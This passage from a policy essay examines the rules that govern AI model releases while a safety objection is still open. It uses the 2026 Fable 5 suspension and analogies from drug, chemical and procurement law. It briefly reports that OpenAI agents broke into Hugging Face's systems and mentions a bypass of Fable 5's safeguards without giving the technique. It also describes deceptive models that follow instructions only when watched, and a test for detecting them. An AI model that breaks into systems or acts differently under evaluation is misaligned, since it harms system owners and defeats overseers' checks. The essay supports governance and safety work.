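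A workable threshold would let an objection stop a release if the possible harm was severe and the objection rested on one of two grounds. The first is a repeatable failure, which anyone could demonstrate. The second is a gap or faulty inference that undermines the safety case, identified by an appointed reviewer who also says what would resolve it. Differences of judgement would go to the decision-maker as advice.

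The reviewer who wanted twelve languages could still describe the objection as missing evidence about the other six. Someone independent of both the reviewer and the developer would therefore have to classify disputed objections. They could probably do this within a day or two, because deciding whether six languages are a reasonable sample is much easier than deciding whether the model is safe.

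## What happens to the model while a dispute is pending

Settling an objection can take weeks even after everyone agrees that it is serious enough to stop a release. In the invented example, the native speakers finish testing 15 days after the planned launch, and an appeal by either side could add months. Judges and regulators often preserve the status quo until they reach a decision. For an AI model, the status quo depends on who already has access to it.

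If the developer hasn't released the model, keeping things as they are means not releasing it. Customers keep using whatever they used before.

Once the public is using the model, keeping things as they are means leaving it available. Customers may have built products on it, so withdrawing it can hurt them more than a late launch would have. But the danger can grow while the model stays available. If its safeguards are weak in some language, for example, more people may find the weakness each day.

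The result also depends on the date a court uses to define the status quo. American courts often use the last uncontested state of affairs before the dispute. If a reviewer objects ten days before launch and the developer launches anyway, the status quo is the state before launch, so a court could preserve it by ordering the model withdrawn. If the reviewer first objects a month after launch, the model was already in use before the dispute, so a court applying the same test is more likely to leave it up. Reviewers therefore have a good reason to put objections in writing early.

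When only the company's staff use a model, preserving the status quo lets them keep using it. METR argued in 2025 that internal use can be dangerous even if the public never gets access. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the company could use it to build a more dangerous successor with little outside scrutiny. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were in internal use, so a ban on public release wouldn't have stopped them. Blocking public release could also increase internal use, because the company could use computing power meant for customers for research instead.

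How much internal use matters during a dispute depends on the objection. The English-only objection is about strangers getting help with a biological weapon, so internal use is less of a concern because a company can identify and monitor its own staff. If the reviewer instead suspected the model of hiding its motives, using it as a research agent inside the company might be more dangerous than releasing it in a public chat product. An interim rule should therefore restrict the use that the objection is about, which may not be the public release.

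An interim order has to come before a developer publishes a model's weights to be of much use, because there is little left to preserve afterward. A regulator could still make the developer take down its own copy and stop publishing updates, which might slow new downloads.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a model off the market during a disagreement with its developer about how dangerous the model was. This was an export control order, not an objection to a safety case, and no reviewer had the power to trigger it. But it gives some idea of how disruptive an interim block on a widely used model can be and how little procedure it may involve.

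Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

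At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could access either model. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the episode. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

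Anthropic and the US government disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a bypass. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had tried to get the release paused.

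These accounts are compatible. Anthropic may well have known that officials were worried without having a written statement of the evidence or of what it would have to do to keep the model online.

They also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Sacks said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and argued that withdrawing models over flaws of this kind would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company later reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report.

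The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives the best argument for the government. Anthropic thought Fable 5 too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so the model might be dangerous enough to justify intervention if people could easily bypass those safeguards. That would be a good reason to act if the bypass gave access to the abilities that worried Anthropic. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests that it didn't, though officials didn't have the full results when they sent the letter.

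Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the government had acted on its own assessment of the risk of letting the model spread, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was a job for another part of the department and mentioned CAISI. Other departments had not conducted a review, and Kessler said the law didn't require one.

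### How the models came back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return, but only for approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the approved list, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick could change the list at any time.

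Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Officials knew which organisations would use it, whereas Fable 5 had to be safe enough for anyone with an account.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

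Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to tell which part of the original concern justified withdrawing the model from everyone.

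More broadly, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, and quickly share news of significant bypasses. These measures might prevent a similar dispute by revealing disagreements before a model is released to the public.

### Cost, notice and appeal

Fable 5 had been out for three days when the order arrived, but Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's customers had to find every product and internal tool that relied on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned them to check for software that called the model indirectly or switched to the newest version automatically. Spencer Fane notes that many contracts give customers a credit for a short outage and let them cancel after a long one,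 but the 18-day outage fell between the two.

Some of the damage may last longer than the suspension. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, Kahn (2026) suggested that the order could make investors less enthusiastic about Anthropic's planned share listing. According to an article in Lawfare, the order also reduced trust in American developers among users worldwide, and that trust will be hard to rebuild. Multiplying a daily cost by the number of days would miss these losses, so it probably understates the cost of withdrawing a popular model relative to the cost of delaying a new one.

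The way Commerce wrote the order also caused some of the harm. It restricted foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. A short private consultation might have revealed this and produced a narrower measure, such as an immediate filter for the reported technique. The flaw stays open during a consultation, but the developer can start repairing it in the meantime.

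Rozenshtein points out that the wording, by barring foreign staff, could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Foreign staff officially regained access to Mythos 5 only with the letter of 26 June. A rule that suspends internal use should therefore exempt people working on the safeguards and the reviewers checking their work.

Within a week, four House members asked about the missing procedure in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked when officials had first raised their concerns, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to respond. They also asked what would end the restriction, who would decide, and whether Commerce had judged other companies' models by the same standard. A law on interim blocks should answer those questions before anyone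 uses it.

Anthropic's options for appeal were poor. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, a company has 45 days to appeal many of the bureau's actions, and the Under Secretary must decide within a "reasonable time". The action stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. The rules don't specifically mention letters like the one Anthropic received. If they did apply to that letter, the appeal would have gone to Kessler, the official who later defended the order to Congress, or to someone Kessler had chosen.

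A court might have been more receptive. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the weights or code. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, partly on those grounds, but the government lifted the controls a week later. An interim order can easily end before a court decides whether it was lawful, and by then most of the harm to customers has already happened.

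The settlement didn't prevent this from happening again. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's final letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. Under Anthropic's June framework, provisional remedies would lapse unless a court upheld them, which would at least have limited the wait.

### How other law treats the interval

Some laws suspend a decision as soon as someone challenges it, while others leave it in force unless a judge intervenes.

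American procurement law includes a well-used example of an automatic stay. A company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. If it files in time, the agency must stop the contract until GAO rules, which must happen within 100 days.

The agency can override the stay, but it must give its reasons in writing. Before awarding the contract, it must find that "urgent and compelling circumstances" won't permit waiting, according to OpenJurist's *31 USC 3553*. After the award, it can instead find that continuing is in the best interests of the United States, according to Arnold & Porter's *Establishing Trends in Override Case Law* (2007). The law thus makes it easier to continue a contract than to award one. The law firm Peckar & Abramson says overrides are relatively uncommon and that the protester can challenge them in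 court.

In fiscal year 2025, GAO upheld 53 of the 380 protests it decided on the merits, or 14 percent (GAO, 2025). So most protests that reached a ruling had delayed a contract over a claim that failed. But 52 percent of protesters got some kind of relief, because agencies often changed course before GAO ruled. Some agencies presumably found real mistakes, and others may have wanted to avoid a delay. GAO can't say how many acted for each reason, because agencies don't have to report why they changed course.

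GAO met its 100-day limit for every protest in fiscal 2025 and 2026. But a federal shutdown stopped its work for 43 days in late 2025, so GAO extended the deadlines in 249 pending cases. A similar rule for AI, with a stay that lasts until someone decides, would need a plan for when that person can't work, because the stay would otherwise get longer.

In one case from the 2025 report, the Air Force required bidders to offer portable satellite terminals that were already certified. It then chose an uncertified terminal for $180 million and let the supplier seek certification afterwards. ATP Gov, which had offered a certified terminal for $300 million, protested too late to get the automatic stay, so the winning supplier kept working during the protest.

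GAO ruled for ATP Gov in December 2024 and recommended evaluating the bids again or revising the requirements. The Air Force didn't dispute GAO's reading of the facts or the law, but refused to follow the recommendation because starting again would cost too much and take too long. GAO concluded that ATP Gov was left with no effective relief. A developer that launches first and tests later could make the same argument. By the time the reviewer wins, the disruption to customers may have become the best reason to keep the model deployed.

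When someone appeals certain permits from the US Environmental Protection Agency, such as those for discharging waste into water, the rules suspend the contested terms until the agency makes its final decision. Until then, an existing plant keeps operating under the matching terms of its old permit. A new plant has no permit during that time, even if the appeal concerns only one term of the permit.

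A company can appeal some decisions that the European Chemicals Agency makes under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. Many of these decisions order a company to test a substance or supply more data. Filing an appeal automatically suspends the decision, so the company can put off the tests until the agency's Board of Appeal rules, which can take a year or more.

Under the EU treaties, by contrast, bringing a case before the EU's courts doesn't suspend the challenged decision, though the court may order a suspension. To get a suspension, the applicant has to show that its case is plausible and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the ruling. The judge then weighs the interests on both sides. A developer that sued over a European Commission order to withdraw its model would normally have to comply while the case was pending.

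American courts use a similar test, which the Supreme Court set out in Nken v. Holder in 2009. Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian seeking asylum, wanted to stay in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation order. The Court held that a judge deciding whether to suspend an order should consider four things:

- whether the applicant has made a strong showing that they are likely to win
- whether they will suffer irreparable harm without a stay
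- whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties
- where the public interest lies

The first two factors matter most, and a mere possibility of irreparable harm isn't enough. The Court thought deportation was not always irreparable, partly because people who won their cases could come back. In 2012 the government admitted it had given the Court an inaccurate account of how it helped them return. So a judge deciding whether to let a model launch should be careful about a developer's assurance that it could withdraw the model later, and should ask to see how.

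### Applying these rules to the invented example

Suppose a panel blocks the release because of the English-only tests, and the developer appeals. Or suppose instead that an official overrides the objection, and the reviewer appeals. In both cases, the model is still unreleased and the law allows the appeal.

| Rule | Developer appeals against a block | Reviewer appeals against an override |
|---|---|---|
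| Bid protest | The model stays unreleased | The release waits up to 100 days, unless an official gives written reasons to proceed |
| Environmental permit for a new plant | The model stays unreleased | The model stays unreleased |
| REACH appeal | The developer can release the model | The block returns |
| EU courts | The model stays unreleased unless a judge suspends the block | The developer can release the model unless a judge suspends the override |
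| Nken v. Holder | The model probably stays unreleased | The developer can probably release the model |

The REACH rule favours whoever appeals, which is tolerable when the decision is an order to run more tests on a chemical already in use. The same rule would make a block on an AI release nearly useless, because the developer could file an appeal and publish the weights the same day. Losing the appeal a year later would not undo the release.

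The two court tests favour whoever won the first decision. If the developer appeals, its main loss is money, which judges don't usually regard as irreparable harm unless it threatens the company's survival. Some American courts make an exception when the company could never recover the money from the government, so a developer might do better in those courts.

The reviewer has a harder time under Nken, because irreparable harm means harm to the applicant, and the victims of a biological attack would probably be strangers. The judge could consider them under the public interest, but the reviewer would still be weak on one of the two most important factors. The reviewer also can't show that harm is likely, because nobody has run the tests. A court could therefore let the model launch on schedule without finding that its safeguards worked. Congress could avoid this by letting an appointed reviewer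 rely on harm to the public.

The bid-protest rule suits the English-only dispute better. The reviewer's appeal would hold the release, and the native speakers would finish long before day 100. An official who wanted to launch sooner would have to explain why. Lost sales probably wouldn't count as urgent and compelling, but a disease outbreak that the model could help doctors contain might. But in procurement, the agency that wants the contract can override the hold itself, and a chief executive with the same power could do so for every launch.

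A hundred days is also far too long for most AI disputes. At the $20 million a day assumed earlier, a stay that long would cost $2 billion, and the developer might have a newer model ready by the time it ended. If reviewers lost as often as bid protesters do in cases that reach a ruling, most of that money would go to delays caused by mistaken objections. A stay of about 30 days would give the native speakers enough time and cost less than a third as much.

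The permit rule is the most cautious for a new model, but it discourages developers from appealing conditions. If a regulator approved a new model on condition that it answered only in English, a developer that contested this condition would lose permission for the English version too, so it would probably accept the condition. The rule encourages appeals when a model is already on sale, because a developer ordered to adopt stricter filters could keep using the old ones until its appeal ended.

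If a release would be hard to reverse, a reviewer's appeal should hold it for a short, fixed period, but a developer's appeal shouldn't lift a block by itself. For a hosted model already in wide use, an untested gap is a weak reason to cut off every user. Restricting the disputed use would usually make more sense, and full withdrawal should be reserved for repeatable failures that could cause severe harm.

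### Limited access, added safeguards and older models

An interim order can allow some access to a model without releasing it to everyone. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and the government used limited access and extra safeguards, and customers could use an older model instead. Each of these measures leaves a different part of the risk in place.

Limited access works when the danger depends on who is using the model. The developer in the invented example could give the twenty English-speaking hospitals access on the planned date. But most of the public would still have to wait, and whoever chooses the approved customers can favour some over others. Spencer Fane reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable.

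Added safeguards let more people use the model. Anthropic was able to train its new classifier within 18 days because it had a report of a specific technique. The English-only objection doesn't identify a technique, or even a language, so the developer wouldn't know what to train a filter against. The developer could instead block every language except English. If the blocked languages made up 30 percent of use, the block would cost about $6 million a day instead of $20 million. The reviewer would need to check that the block held when users mixed or disguised languages, which is a narrower question than whether the safeguards work in every language.

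With a rollback, customers get an older model until the dispute ends. The developer could answer requests in English with the new model and send all others to the previous one, so that nobody loses service entirely. Greenberg Traurig cautions that a customer may have to review its policies, contracts and validation procedures before switching. A rollback is therefore less disruptive if the developer has kept the older model running and its customers have tested it.

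A rollback reduces the danger only if the older model lacks the disputed ability. When Fable 5's new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. If those results were harmless, the rollback gave users somewhat lower quality for little gain in safety. If they were dangerous, the fallback would be safe only if Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped them. In the invented example, the reviewer should ask how much the previous model could help with a biological weapon before accepting it as a substitute.

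The developer could restrict a disputed model's use inside the company by giving access only to the safeguards team and outside reviewers, and by not letting it run as an autonomous agent. These limits would considerably reduce the risk from suspected hidden motives but would do little to address the English-only objection. They would also slow the company's research, which gives staff a reason to ignore them, so outsiders would need access to usage records to check compliance.

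None of these measures works once the developer has published the weights, but a developer planning an open-weight release could offer only hosted access until the dispute ended. Researchers who wanted to modify the model or run it privately would have to wait. Other customers could use it in the meantime, and if the native speakers found a language in which the filters worked poorly, the developer could still repair the filters or switch the model off.

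## Whether putting the burden of proof on the developer settles the default

Requiring a developer to prove that its model is safe doesn't settle whether it can release the model while a reviewer still has doubts. For 24 years, American drug companies had to show that new drugs were safe, but the same law let them start selling if the government didn't object in time. The company's burden and the government's deadline are separate rules, and a legislature can adopt either with or without the other.

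### What the burden of proof leaves open

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. Whoever has the burden of producing evidence must offer some or lose straight away. Whoever has the burden of persuasion loses if the decision-maker still can't decide after considering all the evidence. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker has to be. In most American civil cases, a claim only has to be more likely true than false, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

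In the invented example, a law might require the developer to produce tests in languages other than English and to persuade a regulator, with 95 percent confidence, that the safeguards work. The law would still need to specify whether the release may go ahead if the regulator hasn't finished reading the results by the planned date.

When the regulator does reach a decision, the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof together set one threshold, the probability of a harmful flaw above which a release is blocked. With the earlier figures for a hosted model, blocking is the better choice if that probability is above 7.2 percent. Congress could require the developer to show at least a 92.8 percent chance that the model has no such flaw, or let the regulator block the model by showing more than a 7.2 percent chance that it has one. Given the same evidence, both rules would block the same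 releases.

The developer and the regulator rarely start with the same evidence, though, so it matters a good deal who has to produce it. If the regulator has to show a 7.2 percent chance of a flaw and nobody has tested other languages, it may have no evidence to offer. If the developer has to show that the safeguards work, the missing tests count against the developer, which then has a reason to hire native speakers to run them.

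All of this assumes the regulator reaches a decision, and a regulator with too few staff may not. The table lists a real system for each combination of who bears the burden of proof and what happens if the regulator doesn't decide.

| | No decision in time keeps the applicant waiting | No decision in time lets the applicant go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant must show safety | US drugs since 1962 | US drugs from 1938 to 1962 |
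| Someone else must show danger | Illinois concealed-carry licences after a police objection | New US chemicals from 1976 to 2016 |

Illinois has an unusual system for licensing people to carry concealed guns. Police can object to an applicant if they reasonably suspect that the person is dangerous. A state board must then clear the applicant unless it finds that the person is more likely than not to be dangerous. But the applicant can't carry a concealed gun until the licence arrives, even if the board is late. A similar AI law would let a reviewer's objection delay a release, but someone would have to show that the model was dangerous to block it permanently.

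The FRONTIER Act resembles the old chemicals law, because the Secretary of Commerce has to find a danger to block a release, and the developer can release the model if the secretary does nothing. Affirmative safety belongs in the top row because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, but a legislature could put it in either column. Its supporters would probably assume that a model stays off the market if the regulator does nothing, but they would need to write that into the law.

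### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture's safety. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit safety tests before selling a new drug. The FDA could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate, so the burden of proof was on the company. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA refused it or extended the wait, which it could do only up to 180 days.

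In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier, reviewed the application and thought the safety data were poor. In November, shortly before the 60-day review period ran out, she told Merrell that its application was incomplete. Merrell sent more material, which started a new 60-day period, and she found that material inadequate too.

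Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal that linked thalidomide to nerve damage. She asked Merrell about it, and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell's representatives called and visited her, and complained to her superiors. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the German manufacturer took it off the market. Merrell withdrew its US application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide, and the FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States.

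Kelsey's first objection was much like the English-only one. She had found a gap in the evidence but didn't know that the drug caused birth defects. If she had needed to prove a danger in November 1960, she would have lost. Her case is famous because she turned out to be right, and we can't tell from it how many harmless drugs other officials delayed in the same way.

If Kelsey had done nothing, the law would have let Merrell sell thalidomide after 60 days. The drug stayed off the market because she read the file in time and could restart the 60-day period by calling the application incomplete. An official with a heavier workload might have let the deadline pass. Americans could then have bought the drug by Christmas, even though the burden of proof was still on Merrell.

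The 1938 law also allowed companies to give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use. Merrell sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 patients, and those tablets caused some of the American birth defects. Kelsey's objection stopped sales but not this distribution, much as a ban on public release would not stop a company's own staff from using a model.

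In October 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug. The FDA still had a deadline, but a company could no longer start selling just because the agency had missed it. Congress also required companies to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

### What the 1962 law cost

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 drug amendments had done patients more harm than good. He used the pattern before 1962 to predict that companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year without the amendments. They actually introduced about 16. After weighing the value of the missing drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, he estimated that the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on all their drug spending.

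Other researchers soon found that some drugs reached British patients years before they reached American patients, a gap that became known as the "drug lag". Patients who die waiting for a drug are hard to identify, so regulators face less pressure over those deaths than over harm from a drug they should have refused.

One reply to Peltzman is that the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries. In 1978, the economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain. They found that the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The additional American decline is substantial, but smaller than a simple comparison of the years before and after 1962 would imply.

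Another reply is that many of the missing drugs would have been of little value. After 1962 the FDA had the National Academy of Sciences review drugs that had reached the market under the old law, and eventually judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Peltzman inferred a drug's value largely from how much of it people bought, which is a poor guide if doctors and patients can't tell whether a drug works.

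The bigger difficulty in using this evidence to choose a default for AI releases is that Congress changed several rules at once. Companies had to run expensive trials to show that drugs worked, and that alone would have discouraged some of them even if the old 60-day rule had survived. Peltzman's figure is therefore an estimate for the whole package, and it can't isolate the effect of no longer treating the FDA's silence as permission.

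Later experience suggests that a good part of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for staff, and approval times fell by roughly half over the following decade, even though companies still needed positive approval.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 started from the opposite assumption. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but had to submit only the data it already had. If the EPA took no action within 90 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could begin production. To restrict production, the EPA had to make a finding about the chemical's possible risks or how many people it would reach. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of notices included health or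 safety tests, so the EPA often had little to base a finding on.

EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that before 2016 the agency made a risk determination on about 20 percent of new chemicals. It "dropped" the other 80 percent from further review, and companies could sell them without a determination.

In 2016 Congress required the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before anyone could manufacture it. The law kept the 90-day deadline, but if the EPA misses it, the company gets its fee back and must still wait for permission to sell. The change gave the agency about five times as many findings to make. By 1 August 2025 it had finished 2,321 reviews under the new law.

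| Result | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company could sell the chemical without restrictions | 787 | 34% |
| The company could sell it with restrictions | 1,036 | 45% |
| The EPA kept it off the market, at least until further tests | 23 | 1% |
| The company withdrew its notice | 475 | 20% |

The EPA restricted or barred the chemical in almost half the completed cases, whereas under the old law it made no determination on most chemicals. Some of the chemicals it used to drop would probably have faced restrictions if it had examined them more closely. The two periods aren't directly comparable, because the 2016 law also changed what the agency had to consider. The EPA may also have been about to refuse some of the 475 withdrawn chemicals, while others may have been harmless products whose makers got tired of waiting.

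Outright refusals were very rare. Ten of the 23 date from a single year, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those. Blocking a product whenever the regulator doesn't respond doesn't seem to have made this regulator eager to refuse products.

It did produce a long queue. GAO found in 2023 that the EPA typically met the 90-day deadline for less than 10 percent of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. On 1 August 2025, the EPA had 427 notices under review. It had completed 126 in the previous ten months while receiving 138 new ones. At that rate, the agency would need almost three years to clear the existing cases even if no more arrived.

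The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, counted 446 chemicals under review in early 2026. Of these, 409 had waited more than 90 days and 307 had waited at least a year.

For GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), investigators interviewed representatives of 19 manufacturers, and 16 reported delays. Eleven said the review process had hurt relations with customers, and ten said it had affected their companies financially. The sample was small, GAO didn't check every claim, and the companies have an interest in a quicker process. Six pointed out that slow reviews give an advantage to chemicals already on sale. This should worry supporters of strict review, because if a new chemical is safer than the one it would replace, the delay keeps people exposed to the worse one.

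The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a developer's new model has much better safeguards in English than its old one, but its safeguards in other languages are untested. While the regulator studies the new model, English-speaking users stay on the old one. If the rule calls for a review only of new products, the regulator won't compare the two models unless someone requires it to.

Manufacturers and environmentalists agree that the EPA has too few people. Manufacturers interviewed by GAO also complained that reviewers lack expertise. In Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process*, Bennett, a critic from the advocacy group PEER, partly blames the companies. He says that 36 scientists handle thousands of requests, and that for some requests they get the chemical's name, the abstract of one industry study and 90 days to judge the risk.

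The agency's figures partly support both sides. Of the 427 notices, 294 were awaiting action by the EPA. The other 133 were awaiting action by the company, which had to either send more information or sign an order setting out restrictions. Under the new law, a company that submits an application with little information lengthens its own wait, whereas under the old law it could submit the same application and let the review period run out.

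The EPA also offers a quicker route for products that few people will come into contact with. For example, a company planning to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for an exemption from full review. Requests for this and similar exemptions make up over half of all applications, and the EPA had granted 2,065 of the 2,610 it had finished with since 2016. A launch to twenty English-speaking hospitals could get a similar exemption, leaving regulators more time for the public release.

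A frontier AI regulator would review far fewer products than the EPA, which receives about 500 notices and applications a year. But each review would be harder, and an AI model loses its value faster than most chemicals do. A year's delay is expensive but tolerable for the maker of an industrial solvent. A frontier model delayed that long would often never be released, because its developer would have a better one by then.

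### Whether the burden amounts to a ban

The most common objection to putting the burden on developers is that no developer could meet it. Nobody knows what a proof of safety for a frontier model would look like. A law that required one would prohibit every release, however careful the developer was, and its supporters would get a ban without having to argue for one.

This is a good objection to demanding strict proof, but regulators in other industries don't demand it. Wasil and colleagues point out that international standards for electronic safety systems let engineers call a failure "incredible" when its chance is below 1 in 10 million, even though it remains possible. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepts the same principle for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that people can never reduce risks to "precisely zero" but can make them very small.

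However, a numerical limit can be as hard to meet as a demand for proof. If a developer runs n independent trials without a failure, it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A developer could run that many automated requests against a filter, but they wouldn't represent real attacks, because attackers change their methods when one fails. The developer would therefore learn less about its real failure rate than it would from 300,000 representative trials. Nobody can run 300,000 trials to find out whether releasing a model leads to a biological attack.

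The regulator could instead compare the new risk with the risks people already face. US nuclear regulators do this by requiring the risk of death from a reactor accident to be below 0.1 percent of certain other risks to the population. For AI, a developer might have to show that its model adds no more than 10 percent to the danger from models already available. That is easier to estimate than an absolute probability, but the limit would rise as more dangerous models were released. Eight successive models that each added 10 percent would more than double the total danger (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). To prevent this, the regulator would have to measure every model against the same fixed baseline.

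Another way to make the burden achievable is to specify the evidence required rather than the risk. In the invented example, the developer could meet its burden if native speakers of six languages spent three weeks attacking the safeguards without success, and everyone would know when it had done so. But the developer would then aim to pass the test, and the test might leave out what matters, as the standard set of English prompts that caused the dispute did.

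Something similar may be possible even for suspected hidden motives. Wasil and colleagues suggest a test in which a developer has to pick out the deceptive models from a group of perhaps 100 without knowing how many there are. A deceptive model has learned, without anyone intending it, to follow instructions only when it thinks an evaluator is paying attention. The developer would see the models only in situations where deceptive and honest ones behave identically, so it would have to examine their internal workings. A developer could fail this test, and passing would be evidence that its methods work, but it wouldn't prove that the developer's own model was honest, since that model might be deceptive in a way that none of the test models were.

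Putting the burden of proof on the developer amounts to a ban only if the law requires certainty or near-certainty, or if the science can't yet supply any evidence the regulator would accept. The second condition may hold when the question is whether a model has hidden motives, and legislators who would block a model on that ground should say so openly.

### Whether an open objection means the developer has failed

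Suppose Congress puts the burden of proof on the developer, sets a reachable standard and provides enough staff, but the reviewer's English-only objection is still open on release day. The regulator could treat the objection as proof that the developer hasn't met its burden, or only as evidence to weigh against the rest of the safety case.

Treating every open objection as a failure to meet the burden of proof gives the reviewer a veto, with the problems of any veto. It also confuses persuading the reviewer with meeting the legal standard. A reviewer can still have doubts after the developer has met that standard, just as a defence lawyer can after the prosecution has proved its case.

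Treating the objection only as evidence has a different problem, because the answer can depend on an assumption nobody has examined. Under the invented error rates used earlier for the reviewers, the chance of a flaw was 4 percent if the four reviewers who approved had checked other languages, and 57 percent if they hadn't, since only the objection then counted. The developer has since run a machine-translated copy of its requests, and the safeguards held. Suppose they would hold in this test 90 percent of the time if they were sound and 50 percent if a fluent speaker could beat them.

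The new result lowers the 4 percent to about 2 percent, well below the 7.2 percent at which blocking becomes worthwhile, but it lowers the 57 percent only to about 43 percent, still far above that threshold. Whether the developer has met its burden therefore depends on whether the other four reviewers considered languages. A regulator who only counted one reviewer against four might not have asked whether they had.

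One solution is to separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the regulator. An objection that identifies a serious gap could require the developer to produce evidence about that gap. Until the developer does, it hasn't met its burden and can't release the model. After that, the objection counts only as evidence, and the regulator, not the reviewer, decides whether the whole case meets the standard.

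The developer might try to meet this duty with a weak answer. The machine-translated test was a genuine effort, but the reviewer had good reasons to think it weaker than a test by native speakers. Someone would have to decide quickly whether the test was a serious enough answer.

When the EPA officially finds that it has too little information about a new chemical, it issues an order that either requires tests before the company can sell the chemical or allows restricted sales while the company gathers the data. Missing evidence prevents unrestricted approval, but it doesn't always keep the product off the market. An English-only launch would fit the second type of order.

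There still has to be a rule for whether the developer can launch if it answers the objection and the regulator doesn't respond for a month. Supporters of affirmative safety would presumably say it can't. That seems right for published weights, because the regulator could do little after release. But when the model is hosted and the developer has thoroughly answered a narrow objection, the EPA's backlog is a strong reason not to make the developer wait for as long as the regulator takes.

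### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

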